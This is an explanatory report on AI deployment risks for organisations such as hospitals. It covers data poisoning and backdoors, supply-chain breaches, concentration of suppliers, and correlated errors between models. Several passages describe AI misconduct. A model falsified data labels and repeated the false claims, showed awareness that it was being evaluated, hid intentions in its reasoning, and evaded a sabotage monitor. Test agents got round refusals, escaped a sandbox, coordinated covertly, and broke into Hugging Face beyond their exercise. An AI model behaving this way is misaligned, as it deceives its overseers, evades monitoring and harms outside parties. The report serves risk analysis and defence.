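Developers train models on huge collections of text, including material from the public web. An attacker who gets the right documents into the training data can make a model behave differently when a particular phrase or situation appears. This attack is called data poisoning, and the hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. The model works normally until it is triggered, so a deployer could use it for months without any sign of trouble.

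Research by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in October 2025 suggested that poisoning a model may be easier than experts had believed. It is not evidence that anyone has poisoned a model now on sale. But a poisoned model would carry the backdoor into every firm that used it, and those firms would have little chance of finding it themselves.

Even faults without a trigger can be too rare for a customer to find. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task in which the model sometimes falsified data labels. OpenAI reports that it did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In answer to some follow-up questions, Astra repeated the false claims to a human. If a hospital ran 100 test cases on a model with a fault that rare, it would have about an 84 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and with 1,000 cases the chance would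 still be about 18 per cent. Even a million cases would miss a backdoor if none of them contained the trigger.

A model may also behave differently in a test even without an attacker. At one of its higher reasoning settings, Astra mentioned in 41.1 per cent of Apollo's samples that it might be under evaluation. Given this awareness and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developer intends.

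Developers have better tools for finding concealed behaviour than their customers do. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do a normal coding job while secretly committing sabotage, and checked whether monitoring systems detected it. A specialised monitor that had access to both the model's reasoning and its actions caught almost every case. OpenAI's normal production monitor did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that calls in the security team. A monitor would have to detect the same kind of disguised action if the sabotage came from a backdoor rather than an instruction.

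A model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to its intentions. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. A model that can do this might also be able to hide its intentions in its reasoning. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5.

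### Changes that arrive with an update

Replacing a model with a newer version may remove some faults and make others more common, as happened in the move from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra.

Astra was much better than Sol at respecting limits in most of OpenAI's tests. When a workplace system refused an action, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. In some extremely hard security exercises, OpenAI planted an extra target that the models had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it 55.4 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. But in AISI's simulations, which also involved hard security exercises and forbidden targets, Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials.

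OpenAI tested with a planted target and AISI with a simulated internet, which may explain why the results point in opposite directions. A model that behaves better on average will not necessarily behave better in a deployer's own work. OpenAI similarly says in the system card that seeing no failures in these tests does not establish that a model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

A customer can make comparisons like these only if it knows the model has changed. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it originally launched, so a model can change while keeping its name.

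A software vendor could also change a model's instructions without changing the model itself. In OpenAI's office tests, removing the confirmation policy would have raised Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 7.4 to 38.0 per cent. If a vendor dropped a similar policy to make its product faster, a hospital using the product could not detect the change from the model's name or version number.

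Refusing all updates would not solve the problem, even if the supplier allowed it. A firm that stayed with Sol would have avoided whatever made Astra worse in AISI's test, but its agent would have been far more likely than Astra to make unauthorised payments.

### What API access hides and what it supplies

A customer with API access cannot search the training data for planted documents or examine the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. It also sees only the internal tests that the developer chooses to publish.

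OpenAI published a lot about Astra but had to correct some of it. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the system card, it revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a public test of how well models answer health questions, because it had configured the test wrongly. A hospital that chose Astra partly for those scores could have found the mistake only by running HealthBench itself. Specialist evaluators also have limited access. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning.

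In return, the customer gets protection it could not easily build. OpenAI monitors every session in which an outside customer's Astra model uses tools, and the monitor has access to the model's reasoning as well as its actions. In the internal version of the system, alerts go to staff who can stop the work. OpenAI expects monitors to recognise many highly destructive acts without seeing the model's reasoning, but finds subtler misbehaviour hard to distinguish from honest mistakes. A monitor might therefore detect an agent deleting a whole database, but 40 missing evening doses would look like routine editing to anyone who did not know the patients.

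Monitoring can also be too slow. An alert that a person had to read first would have come too late for PocketOS. A developer also cannot monitor requests it never sees, such as those sent under Amazon Bedrock's ordinary terms.

The developer can also keep a faulty model off the market or withdraw it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users accurately what it had done, said Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems (Eastern Eye, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*). No customer had to do anything, and few could have found the problem themselves. Withdrawing a model already in use would stop the fault for every customer at once, but it would also cut them off as suddenly as Fable 5's users were in June. It would not restore anything an agent had already deleted.

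## Attacks through suppliers and on companies with no AI contract

A company that tightly controls its own AI agents can still be harmed by events elsewhere. Attackers may break into one of its AI suppliers. Even a company with no AI contract can be harmed if a developer loses control of agents it is testing, or if criminals use a frontier model in an attack.

### The breach at OpenAI's analytics supplier

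Mixpanel sells software that tracks how people use a website, and OpenAI used it on the site where API customers manage their accounts. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had copied some of its data. It told OpenAI it was investigating but did not share the affected data until 25 November, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025).

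The data could include customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but not their prompts, passwords, API keys or payment details. The main danger was therefore phishing, because a criminal who knows who manages a firm's OpenAI account can send that person a convincing fake message about it. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and announced stricter security requirements for all its suppliers.

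Most of the people affected were OpenAI's API customers, who could not have prevented the breach. They had not chosen Mixpanel, and many probably did not know it held their details. They could limit what criminals did with those details by requiring multi-factor authentication, as OpenAI recommended. A hospital that used OpenAI's models only through a software vendor would have had no OpenAI account, so any names exposed would have been those of the vendor's staff.

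### The LiteLLM package and Mercor

LiteLLM is a free software library that connects applications to AI services from many developers. The security firm Snyk estimates that programmers typically download it millions of times a day (cited in Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM with hidden code that collected passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials. LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they ran on their own software. The bad versions were online for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), although an alert from NHS Digital gives times almost three hours apart.

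A few hours was enough to affect many firms. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that the security company Hudson Rock found an archive of stolen files linked to 2,488 business domains, and that another company, CloudSEK, estimated the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations. These figures count organisations whose credentials may have leaked, and criminals may not have used all of those credentials.

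Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about that claim. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and a class action covering more than 40,000 people followed, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

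Unlike Mixpanel's victims, many LiteLLM users could have avoided the harm by "pinning" the library, which means telling their software to install one exact version and ignore newer ones. Firms whose software fetched the latest version that day were exposed, but those that had pinned an earlier version were safe, as were those that used LiteLLM's official packaged release, where the maintainers had done the pinning.

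A firm can only pin a library it knows it has. LiteLLM is also built into other products, including tools for building AI agents, and a hospital that bought one of these products would not find LiteLLM on any invoice. The people in the class action against Mercor had even less control, because they had no say in what software Mercor installed.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where programmers share AI models and datasets. The break-in happened during an internal OpenAI test that used a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes and turned off some of the safeguards it applies to customers' versions. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6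 Sol played a smaller part.

The exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have been impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try something outside the rules. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

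The agents were meant to work without internet access or any way to communicate with each other, but they all used the same internal store of software packages. On 8 July an agent stuck on an exercise left a request for help in the store, and other agents found it and replied. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the store by 13 July. Agents also used flaws in the store to reach the internet, and shared what they found.

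Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any exercise. They did not expect these answers to count, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scoring software would also check how they had got the answers. Hugging Face seemed likely to hold material on other attempts at the test, which might show how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues think learning about the scoring was a stronger motive than stealing solutions, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the extra check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

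On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed in a public dataset. Over the next three days, about 700 agents combined these with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to get deeper into its systems. They ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for other systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they had administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked machines) less than 13 hours after first running code on a single worker.

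Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their exercise, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew joined in quickly. When one agent hesitated over whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

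Hugging Face's customers seem to have lost little. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the tests, according to a Hugging Face timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). An employee who helped write the company's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

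The damage could have been much worse if the agents had had a different goal. One of them modified a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed a change to the software. None of that agent's changes reached a release. But many other companies install Hugging Face's software, and a malicious change could have spread to them as the bad versions of LiteLLM did.

### Who could have prevented the Hugging Face breach

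Hugging Face was a bystander, because the agents did not reach it through anything it had bought from OpenAI. It discovered the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that the intruder might be its own agents until 20 July.

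OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. By 5 July OpenAI knew that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of its package store. It repaired the store, reported one flaw to the manufacturer and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, a day before the agents started their new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others.

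Hugging Face could have done less than OpenAI to prevent the attack. Its users had exposed the credentials, and nobody, including the company, had known about the flaws in its software. It has since fixed the flaws that let the agents in. It also changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that a faster response might have limited the harm from the attack, which took place over a weekend, but only OpenAI could have stopped the test.

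OpenAI says its customers are better protected. In its preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack outside systems during the exercises fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and tools that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. Hugging Face, however, faced models running without those protections. Developers often turn safeguards off to find out what a model can do, so the version most dangerous to outsiders may be one that no customer ever uses.

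The evidence about OpenAI's missed warnings comes mostly from OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They took no payment from OpenAI and examined over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they spent only six days there and did not study the earlier incidents or the company's response. OpenAI's account is credible partly because much of it is unflattering. But California's attorney general sued the company in November, accusing it of misleading the public about safety (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

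### Other outsiders reached during tests

The incident also involved outside companies other than Hugging Face. A customer of Modal, which rents out cloud computing power, was running an application related to the tests. An agent broke into the application, looked for answers, found nothing useful and then used it to launch attacks elsewhere. Agents also stored stolen credentials in a user's account at another service, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1".

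These two victims had ordinary security weaknesses. The application on Modal did not require a login, and someone had publicly exposed the credential for the account at Organization 1. The agents might have gone elsewhere if basic security had been in place, although agents that could find unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software might have got past a login page too. Modal and Organization 1 could have done little about either weakness. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised.

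Other developers' tests have gone wrong as well. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. In August AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 test runs. That rate is weak evidence of how agents behave in everyday office work, but it is high enough to show that the Hugging Face incident was not a freak case. A test that fails in this way can affect any organisation with a system on the internet, whether or not it buys anything from the developer.

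### Attackers who use frontier models

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsors, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimates, from what it could see of the group's accounts, that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude also made up some results, including credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

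The targets did not need to be Anthropic's customers, and most could not have known that Claude was involved. Anthropic could close the group's accounts once it noticed them, which is an advantage of models that stay on the developer's machines. It could not have cut the group off if the group had been running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open ones, to soon reach capabilities comparable to those in the Hugging Face attack.

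The models have improved a great deal since then, as the Astra models' takeover of AISI's simulated company network suggests. In June, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned that frontier AI would "fundamentally" change both attack and defence within months.

Financial regulators worry about what such attacks could do to a whole sector. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. On 28 August he wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, warning that frontier AI may be able to change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and so undermine confidence across the market, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier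 AI Risks*.

Bailey was especially concerned about concentrated service providers. If hundreds of banks use the same company to process payments, an attacker who disables that company disrupts all of them, including any bank that has never bought an AI product. Customers who cannot make payments may then doubt banks that the attack never reached. Bailey asked financial firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines, and called for their shared suppliers to be resilient. A bank can prepare its own recovery, but it has much less influence over how quickly its payment processor recovers. The Financial Stability Board (2026) also called on governments to support the safe release and deployment of models, which individual banks cannot control.

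In the letter, Bailey warned that such an attack could happen but did not claim that one had.

### How much of this is ordinary cyber risk

Criminals stole data through shared suppliers long before frontier models existed, so a security manager might object that these attacks are not new. In 2023 the Cl0p ransomware gang exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a widely used file transfer tool, and the breaches eventually affected nearly 100 million people, as Nolan notes. In much the same way, the LiteLLM attackers stole credentials from software that many firms shared, and they did not need a frontier model to do it.

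The objection is largely right about methods. Even OpenAI's agents relied on exposed credentials, software flaws and systems that gave intruders too much access. OpenAI concluded that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that strong authentication, separated networks and minimal permissions matter as much as ever. A hospital that neglects these protections is already in danger from human attackers.

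The evidence of change is strongest for speed. OpenAI's agents went from one worker to several clusters in less than 13 hours. If a hospital's security staff work from nine to five on weekdays, an intruder who gets in on Friday evening has about 63 hours before anyone looks, almost five times as long as the agents needed. Human attackers also exploit weekends, but unlike agents, they have to stop to sleep.

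The scale of attacks has changed too. Few criminal groups could put 700 people to work on one target for a weekend, and fewer still could share each discovery with all of them immediately. The agents sometimes blocked each other's work, but an attacker doesn't need perfect coordination if hundreds of attempts can run at once and only one has to succeed.

The cost of an attack may matter most for smaller firms. Suppose attacking a small clinic takes $20,000 of expert labour, works one time in ten, and brings in a $100,000 ransom when it succeeds. The expected return is $10,000, so the attack isn't worthwhile. If a model cuts the cost to $2,000, the attack becomes profitable, even though the clinic's defences are no worse.

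There is less evidence for this fall in cost than for the gain in speed. OpenAI let some of its agents use far more reasoning than its commercial products allow, which takes a lot of computing power. Criminals would also have to pay for failed attempts. Attacks like the one on Hugging Face would become cheap only after prices for a given level of capability fell, and nobody has published a reliable figure for what that attack would have cost an outsider.

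Runaway agents also make it harder for a firm to judge whether it is a likely target. Companies usually ask who would want to attack them and what an attacker could gain. The agent took over the application on Modal to use as a base, but the application held nothing else it needed, so the owner would have seemed an unlikely target by those questions. A hospital could likewise have an exposed server that is worthless to a thief but convenient for an agent with an unrelated task.

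### How defenders use the same models

Hugging Face detected the attack from a pattern that a language model picked out of its security alerts. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. This took hours, when it would usually have taken days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models. This involved sending them large amounts of malicious code, and their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. It advises other firms to choose and test such a model before they need it.

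That advice is hard for a small hospital to follow. Hugging Face employs people who work with AI models every day and already has the computers to run them. A hospital would more likely pay a security company to do the work, and would need to check that that company's models accept such requests. A firm that avoids AI altogether gives up a faster way to notice attackers who use AI.

Models can help earlier too, by finding flaws before an attacker does. OpenAI recommends that companies have their own agents attack their systems continuously to check that the defences still hold. This helps only if the firm can fix what the agents find. Bailey warned in the letter that firms may face more vulnerabilities and have to install fixes faster, which could cause new problems if their testing cannot keep up. A bank might update a web server overnight, but a hospital may have to wait for the manufacturer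 before changing the software in an infusion pump.

Updating faster also raises the risk of installing a malicious version. Firms that installed the newest LiteLLM on 24 March lost their credentials, while those that waited a day were safe. But waiting a day to fix a serious flaw gives an attacker more time than OpenAI's agents needed at Hugging Face. A sensible compromise is to delay routine updates by a few days and install urgent security fixes at once, after checking that they come from the real supplier. That check isn't perfect, since the malicious versions of LiteLLM were released through the official channel under the correct name.

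## Concentrated supply and failures that strike many firms at once

The LiteLLM attack and the suspension of Fable 5 each hit many firms at once because those firms relied on the same product. A firm that looks only at its own systems can easily miss this kind of risk. A hospital may know every AI product it uses, but if its AI assistant fails, its patients' safety also depends on how many nearby hospitals use the same model and whether the alternatives would fail at the same time.

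### How to measure concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while a market with thousands of tiny suppliers scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce that score, which is easier to picture.

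Suppose ten vendors each sell discharge-summary software to a tenth of a country's hospitals. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index by vendor is 10 × 10², or 1,000, so the market looks as competitive as a ten-vendor market can be. But if seven of the vendors use model A, two use model B and one uses model C, the index by model is 70² + 20² + 10², or 5,400, which is equivalent to about 1.85 equal suppliers. A hospital that left a model A vendor and picked another vendor at random would have a two-in-three chance of ending up on model A again.

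### A map of the AI supply chain

Each model's share of a real market is hard to work out because many deals are private. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) instead uses public documents to trace who supplies whom. The researchers started with 36 large model developers and searched Google for each one's partnerships, investments and other deals, month by month from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract the relationships from more than 13,000 documents. After dropping organisations that appeared fewer than three times, they had 4,520 actors and 37,472 links. When they checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were correct in every detail, one had the wrong status, and four could not be verified.

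Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most links. Through the supply of goods and services alone, 924 organisations are within two steps downstream of Anthropic. A hospital whose software vendor buys from Anthropic would be at the second step, although most such hospitals do not appear in the documents.

Cen and colleagues also looked for chokepoints, meaning organisations whose failure could spread between otherwise separate parts of the industry. They used an algorithm to sort actors into clusters whose members deal mostly with each other, then counted each actor's neighbours in other clusters. For links concerning models, OpenAI had 213 neighbours in other clusters, Google 177 and Anthropic 168, while Meta was fourth with 104. For chips and computing power, Nvidia had 165 and AMD was second with 48. Competing developers may therefore depend on the same chip designer.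 A chip shortage would mostly slow the growth of AI services, whereas a failure at a cloud provider could stop them the same day.

The table shows how concentrated the links between companies are, with the index converted to the 10,000-point scale.

| Type of link | Companies | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies | Share of links held by the top tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 200 | 51 | 80 |
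| Chips and computing | 740 | 540 | 18 | 86 |
| Models | 1,204 | 360 | 28 | 85 |
| Data | 559 | 260 | 38 | 71 |

These scores are far below the 5,400 in the hospital example, but the two measure different things. Cen and colleagues counted documented relationships, so a contract that serves millions of people counts as much as a small pilot project. They expect weighting by revenue would probably give higher scores. The index also counts customers as companies, so even a monopolist would score well below 10,000.

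Starting the search with large developers creates the opposite problem. Their deals were found most completely, which makes them look more central than they would in a search that began with hospitals or banks. The ranking is better evidence of which companies matter among those close to the developers than of how much the wider economy depends on them.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures give mixed results. The share of links held by the top tenth of companies has grown since the end of 2023, but so has the equivalent number of companies with equal shares, which points to less concentration. Both can happen if many small firms join the network while the leaders keep making deals.

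### What financial regulators have counted

In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked 118 financial firms who supplies their AI (Finextra, *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*). The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that the three most common suppliers in each category made up 73 per cent of the cloud providers that firms named, 44 per cent of the model providers and 33 per cent of the data providers. Outside suppliers had implemented a third of all AI uses, up from 17 per cent in 2022.

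Those figures set a minimum for the index even without each supplier's share. Three equal cloud suppliers with a combined 73 per cent would contribute about 1,780 points, and three equal model suppliers with 44 per cent would contribute about 650. On this evidence, the banks' AI depended on a more concentrated supply of clouds than of models. But the supply of models would have looked more varied than it was if a bank named its software vendor as the model provider instead of the developer behind it.

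The survey is now two years old, and foundation models (general-purpose models, including frontier models) accounted for only 17 per cent of AI uses at the time. The two regulators scheduled the next survey for 2026, along with a report from their AI Consortium on risks including dependence on a few model suppliers (Crowdfund Insider, *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

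Few authorities know how likely it is that AI systems at different firms will act alike. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey of the Board's members, which received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many of them asked firms about AI from outside suppliers, but only a few asked how important each AI application was to the firm, and few collected data on whether AI was making markets move together. One reassuring finding was that financial firms seemed to be making only limited use of generative AI in critical functions, but the Board reported this in October 2025, before most of the models in this report existed.

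### How correlation limits safety in numbers

Concentration is dangerous mainly because it can make losses arrive together. Suppose that n hospitals each face an uncertain yearly loss from AI failures. Each loss has a variance of σ², where σ is the standard deviation, roughly how far the loss tends to be from its expected value. The average correlation between any two hospitals' losses is ρ, which is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in step. The variance of the average loss is then

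σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

This comes from adding the hospitals' n variances of σ² and a covariance of ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, then dividing by n² because averaging divides the total by n.

If the losses are unrelated, only the 1/n term remains. The standard deviation of the average across 100 hospitals is then a tenth of a single hospital's, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. If ρ is 0.3, it is 61 per cent of a single hospital's for ten hospitals, 55 per cent for 100, and still 55 per cent for a million. As n grows, 1/n shrinks towards zero but ρσ² does not change. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula and calls this remainder a floor. A national health service that pays for all the hospitals, or an insurer that covers them, therefore cannot escape the risk by spreading it more widely.

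Correlation between outages doesn't change the expected total downtime. If each of 100 hospitals loses its AI assistant for one day a year, the total is 100 hospital-days without the assistant, whether or not the days coincide. When the outages fall on different days, a hospital that falls behind can send patients to its neighbours, but it can't if all 100 lose the assistant on the same day.

### Two suppliers with a shared cause of failure

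Using different suppliers lowers ρ, but not to zero if the suppliers depend on the same thing. Two AI developers might rent machines in the same data centre, for example, or a hospital might connect to both through one login service. Engineers use the term "common cause" for a single event that disables several supposedly separate systems.

Suppose each of two suppliers is down for 1 per cent of the year, or about 88 hours. If their outages are independent, both are down at the same time for 1 per cent of 1 per cent of the year, or about 0.9 hours.

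Now suppose that a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a common cause. This cause takes down both suppliers at once for 0.1 per cent of the year, or 8.8 hours. The rest of each supplier's downtime, 0.9 per cent of the year, is still independent and overlaps for about 0.7 hours. The hospital now loses both suppliers for about 9.5 hours a year, nearly 11 times as long as before, even though each supplier is as reliable as it was.

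Adding a third supplier with the same weakness would barely help, because it would remove almost all the independent overlap but leave the 8.8 shared hours. The hospital would gain much more from moving one of its two suppliers to a different data centre.

The share of downtime here is an assumption, and a hospital would struggle to find the true figure because it would have to know where each developer runs its models, which can change. A hospital that bought two developers' models through one cloud service, such as Bedrock, would also lose both if that service stopped working.

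### Algorithmic monoculture

Two models can also make the same mistake. Unlike an outage, this may go unnoticed, because each model's answer seems to confirm the other's. Researchers call the wider problem algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting one crop everywhere. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes it as the tendency of models that share components, such as training data, to fail on the same inputs.

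Missing data is the simplest way this can happen. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has a rare condition, and a developer trains a model on the records of 10,000 patients drawn at random. There is about a 37 per cent chance that none of them has the condition, in which case the model never learns to recognise it. If three developers use the same records, there is the same 37 per cent chance that all three models miss the condition. If each developer collects its own 10,000 records, that chance falls to 5 per cent. Cohen and colleagues analyse a mathematical version of this problem and prove that, in the worst case, no training method can make up for the missing data.

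Frontier developers train on far more than 10,000 records, which makes complete gaps less likely. But they all draw heavily on the public web, so anything missing or wrong there may also be missing or wrong in every model.

People also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In an experiment by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses this history to examine how well one AI model can check another's work. If some cases are hard for both models, the share of errors that get past both is the product of their error rates plus a covariance, which measures how much the models struggle with the same cases.

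For example, a hospital might use one model to draft discharge summaries and another to check them. The drafter makes a serious error in 1 summary in 100. The checker misses 1 in 10 of the errors that the hospital plants at random to test it. Multiplying the two rates suggests that 1 summary in 1,000 will reach a patient's notes with a serious error, or about 22 a year at 60 discharges a day.

But suppose that a tenth of patients have complicated histories, and that the drafter makes all its errors on them, getting 10 per cent of their summaries wrong. The checker also does worse on these patients. It misses 55 per cent of errors in their summaries and 5 per cent in everyone else's, which still averages 1 in 10. The true rate of wrong summaries that get past the checker is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.55, or 5.5 in 1,000. That is about 120 a year, and the hospital's separate tests of each model would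 not have revealed the problem.

Ghanem recommends comparing the checker's miss rate on the drafter's own errors with its miss rate on planted errors. Here the ratio of the first rate to the second would be 5.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two models fail independently. A hospital could measure this with ordinary API access if it had enough summaries with known errors.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

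*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest comparisons so far. It uses the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford University's Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. It compares each pair of models only on questions that both got wrong, because two good models will agree on the right answers.

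When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have more options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

Some pairs of models matched much more closely. A Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A hospital that bought one as a backup for the other would have got practically the same errors from both.

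A multiple-choice test can exaggerate this kind of agreement. Some wrong options are tempting to any reader, and some answer keys are wrong, so two models that agree on the correct answer may both be marked wrong. Wrong keys should affect the best models most, since those models make fewer real errors.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether models agree more often than tempting wrong answers alone would explain. They gave 38 models the questions from ten benchmarks five times each. For every pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question attracted a particular wrong answer, and from this predicted how often the pair would agree. On average, pairs agreed more often than predicted.

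Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which models would fail together. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much more a compression program could shrink two models' answers together than separately. Texts with similar patterns compress well together, even if their meanings differ. After adjusting for how often each character appeared, they used the remaining difference to estimate how differently the models produce text.

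Pairs that differed more on this measure had fewer shared failures on all ten benchmarks. The average correlation was −0.216, after controlling for the models' ability and for differences in the meaning of their answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. That reduction is useful, but even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict. Differences in meaning alone made almost no difference to shared failure, which was 0.141 for the pairs most similar in meaning and 0.139 for the most different. A buyer who chose a second model because its answers differed in meaning would therefore have gained little.

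One advantage of studying forecasts of real events is that no question-writer has chosen tempting wrong answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters.

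The correlation of 0.77 overstates how alike the models are, because Spiro compares every forecast with the same outcome, which alone pushes the correlation up. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have errors with a correlation of exactly 1, even if neither was biased. The models are also several generations old.

Spiro then checked whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The human forecasts moved in the models' direction, but the actual outcomes lay in that direction too, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced the forecasters. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they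 had little reason to copy them, though a tired hospital clerk might copy more readily.

### Capable models from different companies

A company can buy from different developers to reduce the errors its models share, but some may remain. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company make more similar errors on the two leaderboards. They also found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

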